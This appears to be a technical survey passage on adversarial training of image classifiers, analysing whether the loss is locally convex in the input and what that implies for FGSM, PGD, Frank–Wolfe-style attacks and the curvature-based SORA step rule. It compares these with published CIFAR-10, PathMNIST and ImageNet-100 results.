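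The Gauss–Newton term, which should remain when the errors are small, can also shrink greatly. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* reports on a small ReLU network that classified all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 78% of the test images. The largest eigenvalue of its input Hessian was 201 on the test images and 2.7 on the training images. The exact Hessian of a ReLU network consists of the Gauss–Newton term alone, so that term was about 75 times smaller on the training images, where the errors were smaller.

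The argument looks worse in the form in which Mehouachi and Jabari state it, because they split the Hessian using the probabilities instead of the logits. Applied to the loss −log p_y, their formula becomes

H = ∇p_y∇p_yᵀ / p_y² − ∇²p_y / p_y.

The derivative of the loss with respect to p_y is −1/p_y, which approaches −1 as p_y approaches 1. Its absolute value is never below 1, so it does not fade as the argument for convexity assumes. Instead, ∇p_y fades, and so does the term that the argument relies on to be positive. With two classes, a linear margin m and p_y = 0.99, the loss is convex mainly because of the term that was expected to vanish. The curvature along ∇m is 0.0099 times the squared length of ∇m, with 0.0098 coming from that term and only 0.0001 from the positive term.

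The errors in adversarial training are also far from zero. The networks that Mehouachi and Jabari trained at 8/255 misclassified about half of the CIFAR-10 test images under PGD, so even a correct argument about vanishing errors would hardly apply to the perturbed points where those mistakes occur.

Trained networks could still have a convex loss if the logit curvature happens to have the right sign, or if training tends to produce kinks that bend upwards. But this would be a property of particular trained networks, and someone would have to measure it.

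### Measuring convexity at the scale of ε

An FGSM step can never lower a convex loss, because a convex loss satisfies ℓ(x + δ) ≥ ℓ(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient at x, and g·δ is never negative for an FGSM step. Each of the abnormal adversarial examples that Lin and colleagues found, where the step did lower the loss, therefore proves that the loss is not convex over that image's perturbation ball. Their random starts don't affect this conclusion, because clipping to the box never moves a coordinate against the sign of its gradient.

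Abnormal examples, whose loss is lower after the attack step than before it, multiplied as the single-step run collapsed, so further training made convexity rarer in that run. But their rarity in healthy networks is weak evidence for convexity, since the loss can curve downwards quite strongly along the step and still end above its starting value.

Teymourian and colleagues provide indirect evidence from runs in which training did not fail. On CIFAR-10, their curvature-based rule chose the longest permitted step in all but a few early batches, which suggests that strong downward curvature along the FGSM direction was uncommon. They interpret this as a sign that the loss is sufficiently linear, but it is equally consistent with a convex loss or one with mild downward curvature. On PathMNIST, a dataset of human tissue images, the rule readjusted the step throughout training.

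A direct test has to compare points that are about as far apart as the ball allows, because second derivatives at a single point miss the kinks. The gradient of a convex loss satisfies

(∇ℓ(x + u) − ∇ℓ(x + v))·(u − v) ≥ 0

for any two perturbations u and v in the ball. In the one-dimensional example, the second derivative is 1.68 both at x = 0 and at x = 1, which looks convex. The slope, however, falls from 0.477 to −0.477 between the two points, so the product is −0.95 and the test correctly fails.

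Random pairs of points in 3,072 dimensions would probably miss most violations of convexity, so the test needs to search for them. Qin and colleagues used gradient ascent to find the largest linearity error, and the same method would work here if it kept the error's sign and looked for the most negative value of ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ. One negative value disproves convexity for that image. Failing to find one is only evidence for convexity, because convexity over a box is hard to decide.

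A test of local convexity would report the share of images with a violation and the size of the worst violation relative to ε‖g‖₁, the rise in loss that the linear model predicts. It would need to cover every epoch, starting from the random initial weights, and training methods other than ℓp-FGSM. If the downward errors disappeared while the upward ones stayed large, convexity would describe the trained loss better than linearity does. If both shrank together, the loss would just have become more linear. Plots like those of Mehouachi and Jabari could look much the same in either case.

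## What convexity implies for the inner maximisation

It is uncertain whether trained losses are locally convex, but suppose the loss is convex over the perturbation ball. We call ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) the gain of the perturbation δ.

### Bounds on the gain

A convex loss never falls below its linear approximation:

ℓ(x + δ) ≥ ℓ(x) + g·δ.

For the FGSM step, g·δ equals ε‖g‖₁, so FGSM raises a convex loss by at least ε‖g‖₁, and a linear loss by exactly that much. The loss never falls along the step, because its slope starts non-negative and the slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line. A shorter step in the same direction therefore can't reach a higher loss. With two classes, this rules out the distortion that Kim and colleagues measured, in which a network misclassifies an image partway along the FGSM step but not at its end.

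Applying the same inequality in the other direction, from the perturbed point back to the image, gives an upper bound:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ≤ ∇ℓ(x + δ)·δ ≤ ε‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖_q,

where the last step is Hölder's inequality. The gain of a perturbation is thus at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient at the perturbed point. For the best perturbation, it is also at least ε‖g‖_q.

In the valley-shaped example from the first section, 0.1t + t² − 0.2t³ on the interval from −1 to 1, FGSM steps to the right end and gains 0.9. This gain lies between the lower bound of 0.1, the slope at the centre, and the upper bound of 1.5, the slope at the right end. Stepping to the left end would gain 1.1, with an upper bound of 2.5.

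Neither bound limits how far FGSM falls short of the maximum loss. Near-linearity limits this shortfall, but under convexity alone it can be arbitrarily large. For example, the loss 0.1t + a·max(0, −t − 0.5) is convex for every positive a. On [−1, 1], FGSM steps from t = 0 to t = 1 and raises the loss by 0.1, while moving to t = −1 would raise it by 0.5a − 0.1, which is 4.9 for a = 10.

### Why the maximum lies at a corner

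Every point of the ℓ∞ box is a weighted average of its corners. By convexity, the loss at that point is no higher than the same weighted average of the losses at the corners, so at least one corner has a loss at least as high. More generally, a convex function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum at an extreme point, which is a point not between two others in the set. Aktaş and Kroer (2025) review this result in *Strongly Convex Maximization via the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm with the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz Inequality*.

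For the box, the loss has a maximum at a corner if it is convex in each coordinate of δ separately. When the other coordinates are fixed, its maximum over the interval from −ε to ε is at one of the ends. Moving the coordinates to their better ends one after another therefore leads to a corner without lowering the loss. *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) uses this argument for quadratic functions. The argument requires only that the diagonal entries of the input Hessian are non-negative, so the loss may still curve downwards in other directions. The corner reached depends on the order of the coordinates, and on CIFAR-10 the procedure takes about 6,000 forward passes per image.

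How much the result narrows the search depends on the norm. The ℓ1 ball has 2d extreme points, each of which puts the whole perturbation on one coordinate. On CIFAR-10, checking all 6,144 of them would solve the inner maximisation exactly. The ℓ∞ ball has 2^3072 extreme points, too many to check. For the ℓ2 ball, every surface point is extreme, so convexity rules out only the interior.

### Repeating the full step

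After an FGSM step, one can compute the gradient at the new point and maximise the new linear approximation over the whole ball. Repeating this gives

δ_(k+1) = the v in the ball that maximises ∇ℓ(x + δ_k)·v.

For the box, the new perturbation is ε · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ_k)), and if the search starts at δ = 0, the first step is FGSM. The procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956. As Braun, Carderera and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conditional Gradient Methods*, the usual algorithm moves only part of the way towards the point that optimises the linear approximation, so it needs a step-size rule.

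On a convex loss, going all the way is safe. The lower bound, applied at δ_k, gives

ℓ(x + δ_(k+1)) − ℓ(x + δ_k) ≥ ∇ℓ(x + δ_k)·(δ_(k+1) − δ_k) ≥ 0.

The middle expression cannot be negative, because δ_k is one of the candidates for δ_(k+1). For the box, it equals Wang and colleagues' measure of how far an attack has converged. If the loss is convex, one more full step therefore raises the loss by at least the value of this measure.

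Luss and Teboulle (2011), in *Conditional Gradient Algorithms for Rank-One Matrix Approximations with a Sparsity Constraint*, prove that the loss never falls during the search and that the gauge tends to zero. The gauge's values sum to at most the total rise in loss, so after N steps the smallest is at most 1/N of that rise. On a region with flat sides, such as the box, the search ends after finitely many steps, a result that Luss and Teboulle credit to Mangasarian. Each step raises the loss until the gauge reaches zero, so the search never returns to a corner it has left, and there are only finitely many corners. The corner where it stops may not be the best one, and they do not claim that it is.

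For the box, this procedure is PGD with a very large step. Adding 2ε to a coordinate between −ε and ε takes it to at least ε, and clipping then sets it to ε. PGD with a step size of 2ε or more therefore moves from corner to corner in the same way, as long as no coordinate of the gradient is zero. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, study the same large-step limit for other norms and find that projected gradient ascent becomes a power method. This is the standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value by repeated multiplication.

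Without convexity, full steps can miss the maximum. The one-dimensional example of FGSM's failure had its highest loss, 0.693, at a kink halfway along the step. The full-step search goes from the centre to x = 1, where the loss is 0.127. The slope there is negative, so the next step goes to x = −1, where the loss is 0.002. The slope at that end is positive, so the search returns to x = 1 and keeps alternating between the two ends without ever landing on the kink.

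### The fixed-point equation

Mehouachi and Jabari describe the best perturbation by an equation. Let δ* be a maximum over the ball. Moving from δ* towards any other point v of the ball cannot raise the loss, so

∇ℓ(x + δ*)·(v − δ*) ≤ 0 for every v in the ball.

This means that δ* maximises the linear approximation taken at δ* itself. If the gradient there is not zero, the formula for the best step on a linear loss applies, with the gradient at x + δ* in place of g. For the ℓ2 ball,

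δ* = F(δ*), where F(δ) = ε∇ℓ(x + δ) / ‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖₂,

and for a general ℓp ball with p ≥ 2, the coordinates of F_p(δ) are

ε · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ)_i) · (|∇ℓ(x + δ)_i| / ‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖_q)^(q−1).

Mehouachi and Jabari reach the same equations with Lagrange multipliers. They use convexity to show that the maximum lies on the boundary. Convexity also ensures that the gradient at δ* is not zero unless the loss is constant over the ball, because a zero gradient would make δ* a minimum as well as a maximum.

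Every boundary maximum with a non-zero gradient satisfies the equation, but other points can too. Iterating F is the same as taking full Frank–Wolfe steps, so the search can stop at any solution, including one that is not a maximum.

The ℓp-FGSM method computes only the first iterate, F_p(0), which uses the gradient at the image and is the best ℓp step on a linear loss. Mehouachi and Jabari note that linearity and convexity lead to the same perturbation in single-step training. The choice between these assumptions therefore affects only what one can prove about the step.

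The step does change with p. For a gradient of (1, 0.1), the second coordinate of the perturbation is 0.1 times the first for p = 2, 0.46 times for p = 4 and 0.93 times for p = 32, while FGSM makes the two equal. For any finite p, the perturbation also varies continuously as a gradient coordinate passes through zero, whereas under FGSM that coordinate of the perturbation jumps from −ε to ε.

### The convergence condition does not use convexity

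Iterating F costs another gradient each time, so it matters how quickly it converges. For the ℓ2 ball, Mehouachi and Jabari prove that it converges to the only solution if the relative curvature

K = 2ε · M / ‖g‖₂

is below 1, where M is the largest spectral norm of the input Hessian in the ball (the largest absolute value of any curvature). The proof has three steps:

1. Between two points δ and δ′ of the ball, the gradient changes by at most M‖δ − δ′‖.
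2. The gradient's length is therefore at least ‖g‖ − εM = ‖g‖(1 − K/2) everywhere in the ball.
3. Scaling two vectors to unit length leaves them at most 2/(‖a‖ + ‖b‖) times as far apart as before (the Dunkl–Williams inequality), which gives ‖F(δ) − F(δ′)‖ ≤ K/(2 − K) · ‖δ − δ′‖.

If K is below 1, so is the factor K/(2 − K). By the Banach fixed-point theorem, F then has exactly one fixed point, and the iteration converges to it from any starting point. Each step reduces the distance to the fixed point by at least two-thirds when K = 0.5, but possibly by only 18% when K = 0.9.

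None of these steps uses convexity. M depends only on the absolute value of each curvature, so replacing H with −H leaves K unchanged. If K is below 2, the second step shows that the gradient cannot vanish in the ball, which excludes an interior maximum. For example, the concave loss t − ½Mt² on the interval from −1 to 1 has K = 2M. Its peak is at t = 1/M, which is outside the interval whenever K is below 2. For M = 0.4, the maximum is at the right end, as it would be for a convex loss.

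When K is below 1, the loss is also close to linear. The linearity error is at most ½Mε² = (K/4) · ε‖g‖₂, so it is less than a quarter of the predicted gain ε‖g‖₂. The first step therefore gains more than 0.75ε‖g‖₂, and no perturbation gains more than 1.25ε‖g‖₂, so a single ℓ2 gradient step achieves at least 60% of the largest possible gain. The gradient at any point of the ball is also within 30 degrees of the gradient at the image, so their cosine similarity is above 0.866. Mehouachi and Jabari draw a related connection to GradAlign, which they describe as improving the starting point of the iteration.

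The convergence result therefore applies only to nearly linear losses. Convexity would add the most where the loss bends strongly upwards, but K is large there, so the result doesn't apply. For example, K is 40 for 0.1t + t² on the same interval.

The result has other limits. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at the kinks, so no finite M satisfies the first step unless the ball lies inside a single linear region. For p > 2, Mehouachi and Jabari also assume that every gradient coordinate stays away from zero on the boundary of the ball. If the gradient is continuous, each coordinate then has the same sign everywhere on the boundary, and for the box this leaves only one corner that could solve the equation. Their bound for p > 2 also compares F_p(δ) only with F_p(0), but the Banach theorem requires a bound for every pair of points.

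### A convex loss on which FGSM picks the wrong corner

A two-dimensional example shows what can happen when the curvature is not small. Let ε = 1, let the ball be the ℓ∞ box, and let

g = (1, 0.1) and H = 0.5 · [[1, −1], [−1, 1]].

The gain is δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ + 0.25(δ₁ − δ₂)². The eigenvalues of H are 0 and 1, so the loss is convex. The four corners compare as follows:

| Corner | Linear prediction | True gain | Gradient there | Next full step |
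|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | (1, 0.1) | stays |
| (1, −1) | 0.9 | 1.9 | (2, −0.9) | stays |
| (−1, 1) | −0.9 | 0.1 | (0, 1.1) | (1, 1) or a tie |
| (−1, −1) | −1.1 | −1.1 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |

FGSM goes to (1, 1) and gains 1.1, which is exactly the guaranteed minimum. The best corner is (1, −1), with a gain of 1.9. Both corners are fixed points of the full step, so taking more full steps from (1, 1) never leaves it.

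Smaller steps don't help if they follow the sign of the gradient. From the centre, such steps change both coordinates equally, so δ₁ − δ₂ stays at zero, the gradient stays at (1, 0.1), and PGD also ends at (1, 1). Small steps along the gradient itself reach the best corner, because they increase δ₁ faster than δ₂, and once the difference exceeds 0.2, the second gradient coordinate becomes negative.

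A random start can put the search above that threshold. The difference exceeds 0.2 at about 40% of the points in the box, and PGD with small sign steps reaches the best corner, (1, −1), from all of them. With ten random restarts, it would find that corner more than 99% of the time.

Measuring gradient alignment would not have revealed the problem, because the cosine between the gradients at the centre and at the best corner is high, at 0.87. The second coordinate is so small that its sign can flip while the gradient's direction barely changes, and FGSM uses only the signs.

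### Choosing among the corners is hard

With more coordinates, maximising the quadratic term in this example can amount to solving Max-Cut, which is NP-hard. Each node of a graph gets a coordinate of 1 or −1, and each edge adds 0.25(δ_i − δ_j)² to the term. This is 1 if the edge's ends have opposite signs and 0 otherwise, so the best corner gives a maximum cut. The inner maximisation therefore remains NP-hard for a convex loss, even if the image is exactly at the minimum.

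For a quadratic δᵀHδ with no linear term and no negative eigenvalues, Nesterov found a polynomial-time approximation algorithm that always achieves at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the maximum. *Approximation algorithms for noncommutative CSPs* (2023) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. An earlier proof of this limit assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, and *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (2014) removed that assumption. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI has since proved the conjecture.

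Nesterov's guarantee is of little use in training because it relies on a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices. For each CIFAR-10 image, the unknown matrix would have over nine million entries.

According to Aktaş and Kroer, even checking whether a given point is a local maximum of a quadratic over a box is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from points where some gradient coordinates are zero. If every coordinate of the gradient at a corner is non-zero and points out of the box, the corner is a local maximum, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are in the example.

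These results concern the worst case, and the loss of a trained network may well be easier to maximise. If it is, the reason must be a property other than convexity, such as small curvature or a gradient whose components rarely change sign.

### A quadratic upper bound on the training loss

The loss is convex in the logits for every network, so this property is much less controversial than convexity in the input. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) uses convexity in the logits to change the loss that training minimises after the attack has produced a perturbation.

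Let z be the logits of the clean image, z′ those of the perturbed image, p the clean probabilities, and y the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss L with respect to the logits is p − y. Taylor's theorem gives

L(z′) = L(z) + (p − y)·(z′ − z) + ½(z′ − z)ᵀA(z′ − z),

where A is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between z and z′. Convexity means that A has no negative eigenvalues, and none of its eigenvalues exceeds ½ either. The loss therefore satisfies

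L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (p − y)·(z′ − z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

You and Lee train on the right-hand side. They point out that the bound on the second derivatives is enough to derive it, so convexity isn't strictly needed. Convexity adds the matching lower bound, which omits the last term.

Suppose there are two classes and an attack moves the logits from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The true loss at the perturbed point is 0.69, the lower bound is 0.37 and the upper bound is 0.87. If the attack moves them to (−2, 4), the true loss is 6.0 and the upper bound is 9.1. The upper bound grows with the square of the change in the logits, while the loss grows only linearly, so the bound becomes looser as the attack gets stronger.

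The bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, not to the maximum over the ball, so a better perturbation can still produce a higher loss. The new training loss therefore does not change the inner maximisation.

You and Lee added the bound to several existing methods and trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table compares the original methods with versions that use the bound throughout training.

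| Method | Clean, original | Clean, with bound | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 71.1% | 43.3% | 38.5% |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 80.8% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 82.9% | 79.8% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| ELLE-A | 82.1% | 77.6% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.5% | 80.2% | 48.3% | 49.9% |

Four of these methods gain between 1.6 and 2 points of robust accuracy, but clean accuracy usually falls. To reduce that drop, You and Lee also tried a version that shifts gradually from the bound to the ordinary loss. With PGD, it raised clean accuracy to 82.8% and AutoAttack accuracy to 49.0%. The extra computation is modest. N-FGSM, for example, took 0.70 hours instead of 0.58.

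Random-start FGSM got worse. You and Lee suggest that its perturbations are often poor and that the bound then smooths the loss in the wrong places. The low clean accuracy could also be explained by training collapsing early. They kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation images, which after an early collapse would come from a barely trained network.

The benefit shrinks as the radius grows, as expected, because the bound gets looser. For PGD training, the gain in AutoAttack accuracy was 2.1 points at 4/255, 1.7 at 8/255 and 0.7 at 16/255. Some caution is needed with the single-step figures, because You and Lee report two different results for plain N-FGSM at 8/255, 45.2% and 49.0%, a gap larger than the improvement from the bound.

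Training with the bound also lowered the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images. A likely reason is the term ¼‖z′ − z‖², which penalises any change in the logits, even one that doesn't raise the loss. In that respect the method is closer to TRADES and the linearity penalties than to a method based on convexity.

### Reflecting the loss

Since maximising a convex function is hard in general, one might prefer to give the attacker a concave one. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proposed this in 2023. For two classes with margin m, the usual loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). During the attack, they replace it with its reflection about the origin,

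−log(1 + exp(m)),

which is concave in m. They also argue that the attacker should maximise a lower bound on the number of errors, which the reflected loss is, because raising an upper bound need not cause any error.

With two classes, the reflection doesn't change the solution of the inner maximisation, because both losses rise whenever the margin m falls. Their gradients also point in the same direction. The usual loss has the gradient −σ(−m)∇m and the reflected loss has −σ(m)∇m, where σ(m) is the probability of the correct class. FGSM and sign-based PGD therefore compute the same perturbations for either loss.

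The choice of loss can change the result only for attacks that use the gradient's length. The usual loss scales the gradient by σ(−m) and the reflected loss scales it by σ(m). When the network is confident, σ(−m) is close to 0, so an attack on the usual loss barely moves the input, while σ(m) is close to 1. Mianjy and Arora tested this on a network they had trained normally to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, produced an error rate of 23.6% with either loss. The ℓ2 version of PGD produced 0.3% with the usual loss and 25.6% with the reflected one. The reflected loss does better because it avoids vanishing gradients, which are also one of the problems that AutoAttack addresses.

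Concavity does help with the theory. Mianjy and Arora consider a two-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a constant α instead of setting them to zero. They prove that if some perturbation in the ℓ2 ball fools the network by a sufficient margin, PGD on the reflected loss finds one that gives the wrong class at least half as much probability as the first does, minus an error inversely proportional to the number of steps. The perturbation that PGD finds may therefore not change the label.

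The required margin is proportional to 1 − α, which measures how far the leaky ReLU is from linear, so it is zero when the network is linear. A loss that is concave in the margin need not be concave in the input, because the margin can itself be convex or concave in the input. Here too, the guarantee depends on the network being close to linear.

With more than two classes, the attacker has to choose which wrong class to promote, and the reflected loss can lead to a different perturbation than cross-entropy. Mianjy and Arora choose the most likely wrong class. In a small three-class problem, they ranked every perturbation on a fine grid by each loss, and many more of the top-ranked perturbations changed the label when ranked by the reflected loss. Cross-entropy also increases when the third class's score rises, so maximising it can use part of the perturbation budget on that class when the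 budget is barely large enough to change the label.

Targeting the most likely wrong class can also fail. Suppose the logits are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, the image is (1, 0), and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.3. The second class is the most likely wrong one, but it cannot overtake the first within that range. Moving x₂ to 0.3 raises the third logit to 3, above the first class's 2.

On CIFAR-10, the reflection made almost no difference to training. At 8/255 with 32 attack steps, robust accuracy under 50-step PGD was 48.9% with the usual loss and 48.8% with the reflected one, and clean accuracy was 77.9% and 78.0% respectively.

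## The case for estimating curvature of either sign

Assuming that the loss is locally linear or locally convex leads to taking the full FGSM step. Only downward curvature along the step gives a reason to stop earlier, and neither assumption allows much of it. SORA makes no assumption about the sign of the curvature and measures it during training. Two older methods instead bound the curvature in every direction and use the bound to solve the inner maximisation exactly.

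### The best step on a quadratic loss

Take a fixed direction p along which the loss initially rises, so that g·p > 0. According to the second-order Taylor expansion, a step of length α along p changes the loss by

α g·p + ½α² pᵀHp.

If pᵀHp is zero or positive, this gain keeps growing with α, and the best step goes to the boundary. If pᵀHp is negative, the gain is a parabola with a peak at −g·p/(pᵀHp), and the best step stops at the peak or at the boundary, whichever comes first:

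α* = min( α_max, −g·p/(pᵀHp) ).

For FGSM, p is sign(g), g·p is ‖g‖₁ and α_max is ε.

On the concave loss 0.5t − t², FGSM's full step to t = 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, while the rule stops at t = 0.25 and raises it by about 0.06.

A parabola is symmetric about its peak, so a step lowers the loss only if it is more than twice as long as the distance to the peak. Moderate downward curvature therefore weakens the attack without producing the abnormal adversarial examples that Lin and colleagues counted. For instance, if the peak is at 60% of the full step, FGSM still raises the loss, but by only 56% as much as a step that stopped at the peak.

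### Short steps that fool a collapsed network

Teymourian and colleagues looked for this kind of overshooting in a network that had collapsed during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with steps of different lengths and compared it with a network trained on ten-step PGD. Both networks were trained with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack radius | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM |
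|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| 5/255 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| 9/255 | 58.1% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| 13/255 | 49.3% | 0.1% | 40.7% |
| 17/255 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 31.5% |

The PGD-trained network's accuracy falls steadily as the step grows, but the collapsed network is much more accurate at 5/255 than at 3/255. Teymourian and colleagues call the collapsed network's behavior epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist steps of particular lengths. Training at a larger radius moved the peak in accuracy to longer steps.

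They also plotted the loss around images from CIFAR-10, PathMNIST and TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images. In each collapsed network, the loss had a bump close to the image and flattened out further along the FGSM direction. Networks trained without adversarial examples showed no such common pattern. A quadratic can describe the bump but not the flat part beyond it.

### Two gradients that training already computes

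Single-step training computes one input gradient, g, to build the attack, then backpropagates through the network at the perturbed point to update the weights. Continuing that second pass down to the input gives another gradient, g′, with almost no extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues call the cosine between g and g′ PertAlign. It compares the gradients at the two ends of the attack step, whereas GradAlign compares the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby.

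For a short step of length α along v, the second gradient is approximately g + αHv. The part of αHv parallel to g changes only the gradient's length, while the perpendicular part turns it through an angle of about α‖(Hv)_⊥‖/‖g‖. Since cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2 for small angles,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)_⊥‖² / ‖g‖².

In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. GradAlign and ELLE's linearity error began to change at about the same time, so PertAlign's advantage is that it needs almost no extra computation, rather than that it gives an earlier warning. The number of abnormal adversarial examples rose only after the accuracies had separated.

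PertAlign works well as a warning signal, but it can't determine the step length. Its value is the same for H and −H, and it ignores curvature that changes only the gradient's length. The step rule requires a different quantity, computed from the same two gradients.

### SORA step by step

That quantity is the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁, which compares the slope along the attack direction at the end of the step with the slope at its start. SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio, starting at 0.99, and handles each batch as follows:

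1. Draw a random start η from the box, compute the gradient g at x + η, and set p = sign(g).
2. For each coordinate, draw a step length uniformly between 0 and α*.
3. Move each coordinate along p by its own step length, and clip the image to the valid pixel range.
4. Backpropagate at the new point. Update the weights and keep the input gradient g′.
5. Set α* for the next batch to min(α_max, α₀/(1 − v)) if v is below 1, and to α_max otherwise. Then move v 5% of the way towards the current batch's ratio.

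Teymourian and colleagues use α₀ = 0.02 and α_max = 2ε, so that the average step is ε when α* is at its maximum.

Without the averaging, this is the quadratic step. On a quadratic loss, g′ = g + αHp, and so p·g′ = ‖g‖₁ + α pᵀHp. Rearranging gives

α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁) = −‖g‖₁ / (pᵀHp),

which is the distance to the peak. Upward curvature makes the ratio greater than 1, and the rule chooses the maximum step. Downward curvature makes it less than 1, and the step gets shorter once the estimated peak is closer than α_max. For the loss 0.5t − t² and a trial step of length 1, the slope changes from 0.5 to −1.5. The ratio is −3, and the formula gives 1/4, as it should.

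SORA departs from this derivation by applying the step length to the next batch, on the grounds that the weights change little between updates and that all batches come from the same distribution. Its perturbations can also leave the perturbation ball, because SORA clips only to the pixel range. A coordinate can move by up to 3ε. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, a typical perturbation at the maximum setting is about 1.3 times as long as an FGSM step.

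The third change replaces the length of the step actually taken with α₀ in the numerator. This changes the answer, though Teymourian and colleagues argue that it is harmless if α₀ is small enough. If the loss is quadratic with a peak at distance P, then v settles at 1 − α*/(2P), and α* settles at √(2α₀P) instead of P. For a peak at 4/255, SORA would draw steps of up to 6.4/255, with an average of 3.2/255. SORA shortens the step when the loss bends down sharply, but it doesn't locate the peak.

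### What SORA achieves

The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack for an 18-layer network at 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The third row adds Lin and colleagues' penalty on abnormal adversarial examples to N-FGSM.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.8% / 0.0% | 36.5% / 0.4% | 16.0% / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 79.1% / 44.0% | 74.9% / 1.9% | 49.4% / 15.5% |
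| N-FGSM + penalty | 79.4% / 44.0% | 81.4% / 1.9% | 48.3% / 17.2% |
| ELLE | 83.7% / 40.6% | 79.8% / 34.6% | – |
| SORA | 79.9% / 43.8% | 84.9% / 35.5% | 57.3% / 18.6% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.8% / 42.3% | 83.5% / 40.8% | – |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.4% / 46.2% | 77.6% / 50.7% | – |

SORA needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, the same as FGSM, while ten-step PGD needs eleven of each. ELLE uses about twice the time and three times the memory of SORA. The ImageNet-100 figures come from a single run, and the others are averages over three runs.

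On CIFAR-10, SORA does about as well as N-FGSM, but curvature contributes little to this result because the step was almost always at its maximum. With these settings, the step is at its maximum whenever v is above 0.68, so the average slope at the end of the step was usually at least two-thirds of the slope at the start. SORA's robustness on CIFAR-10 must come from its random steps and oversized perturbations.

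PathMNIST is a better test because the rule kept adjusting the step. SORA's robust accuracy was far higher than N-FGSM's but 15 points lower than ten-step PGD's. Two-step PGD, which takes three forward and three backward passes, had 5 points higher robust accuracy than SORA and slightly lower clean accuracy.

Teymourian and colleagues slightly overstate the case for SORA in describing it as the only fast method that consistently matches or beats the best results in every setting. With a wide network on TinyImageNet, N-FGSM reached 16.6% under AutoAttack and SORA 14.3%, although SORA's clean accuracy was 6 points higher. With an 18-layer SENet on PathMNIST, ELLE reached 39.9% and SORA 34.8%. However, SORA never collapsed in these comparisons, using one set of hyperparameters throughout.

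### Is it the curvature estimate that helps?

Teymourian and colleagues removed SORA's components one at a time on PathMNIST and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD:

| Version | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 45.6% |
| Without random step lengths | 85.7% | 45.4% |
| With clamped step size | 86.8% | 34.1% |
| Without the curvature rule | 89.9% | 17.2% |

Removing the curvature rule hurt performance the most. Removing the random step lengths made almost no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that varied steps protect against epsilon overfitting, although the random starts still provided some variety.

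In the hyperparameter search on PathMNIST, raising α₀ from 0.02 to 0.05 with α_max = 2ε lowered PGD accuracy from 45.6% to 19.9%. At 0.05, the rule shortens the step only if v falls below about 0.2. Keeping α₀ at 0.05 but lowering α_max to 1.5ε raised accuracy to 46.9%. In that configuration the rule does not shorten the step until the average slope at the end of the step turns negative, so a smaller maximum step seems to work about as well on PathMNIST as measuring the curvature. The same change lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points. The curvature rule is therefore useful mostly because it finds a suitable step length for each data set without a separate search.

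The competing methods were not easy to tune either. The best N-FGSM setting that Teymourian and colleagues found for PathMNIST reached 37.1% accuracy under PGD, but it lowered N-FGSM's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. GradAlign never got above 8.7% on PathMNIST. ELLE reached 44.2%, close to SORA, with a penalty 16 times the default used in that comparison.

### What one averaged number misses

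The curvature pᵀHp is a single number, while the input Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million distinct entries. Knowing the curvature along p can improve the length of a step, but it can't show that p is the wrong direction. In the two-dimensional example where FGSM picks the wrong corner on a convex loss, the curvature along (1, 1) is zero, so the rule takes the full step, as FGSM does, and misses the better corner.

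SORA also averages the ratio over images. If nine images have a ratio of 1.2 and a tenth has a ratio of −1, the average is 0.98, so SORA would choose the maximum step for all ten. If the loss is quadratic, the tenth image's loss peaks halfway along the step just taken, so that step left its loss unchanged.

Teymourian and colleagues defend a shared step length by arguing that collapse affects all images at once. That is true of the collapse itself, but Lin and colleagues found a few abnormal examples well before it. Kim and colleagues' control experiment also casts doubt on a shared step length, because training collapsed when every image got the same one. Unlike SORA, the control did not adjust the step length in response to curvature, so it doesn't refute SORA, but it suggests that a per-image estimate would do better.

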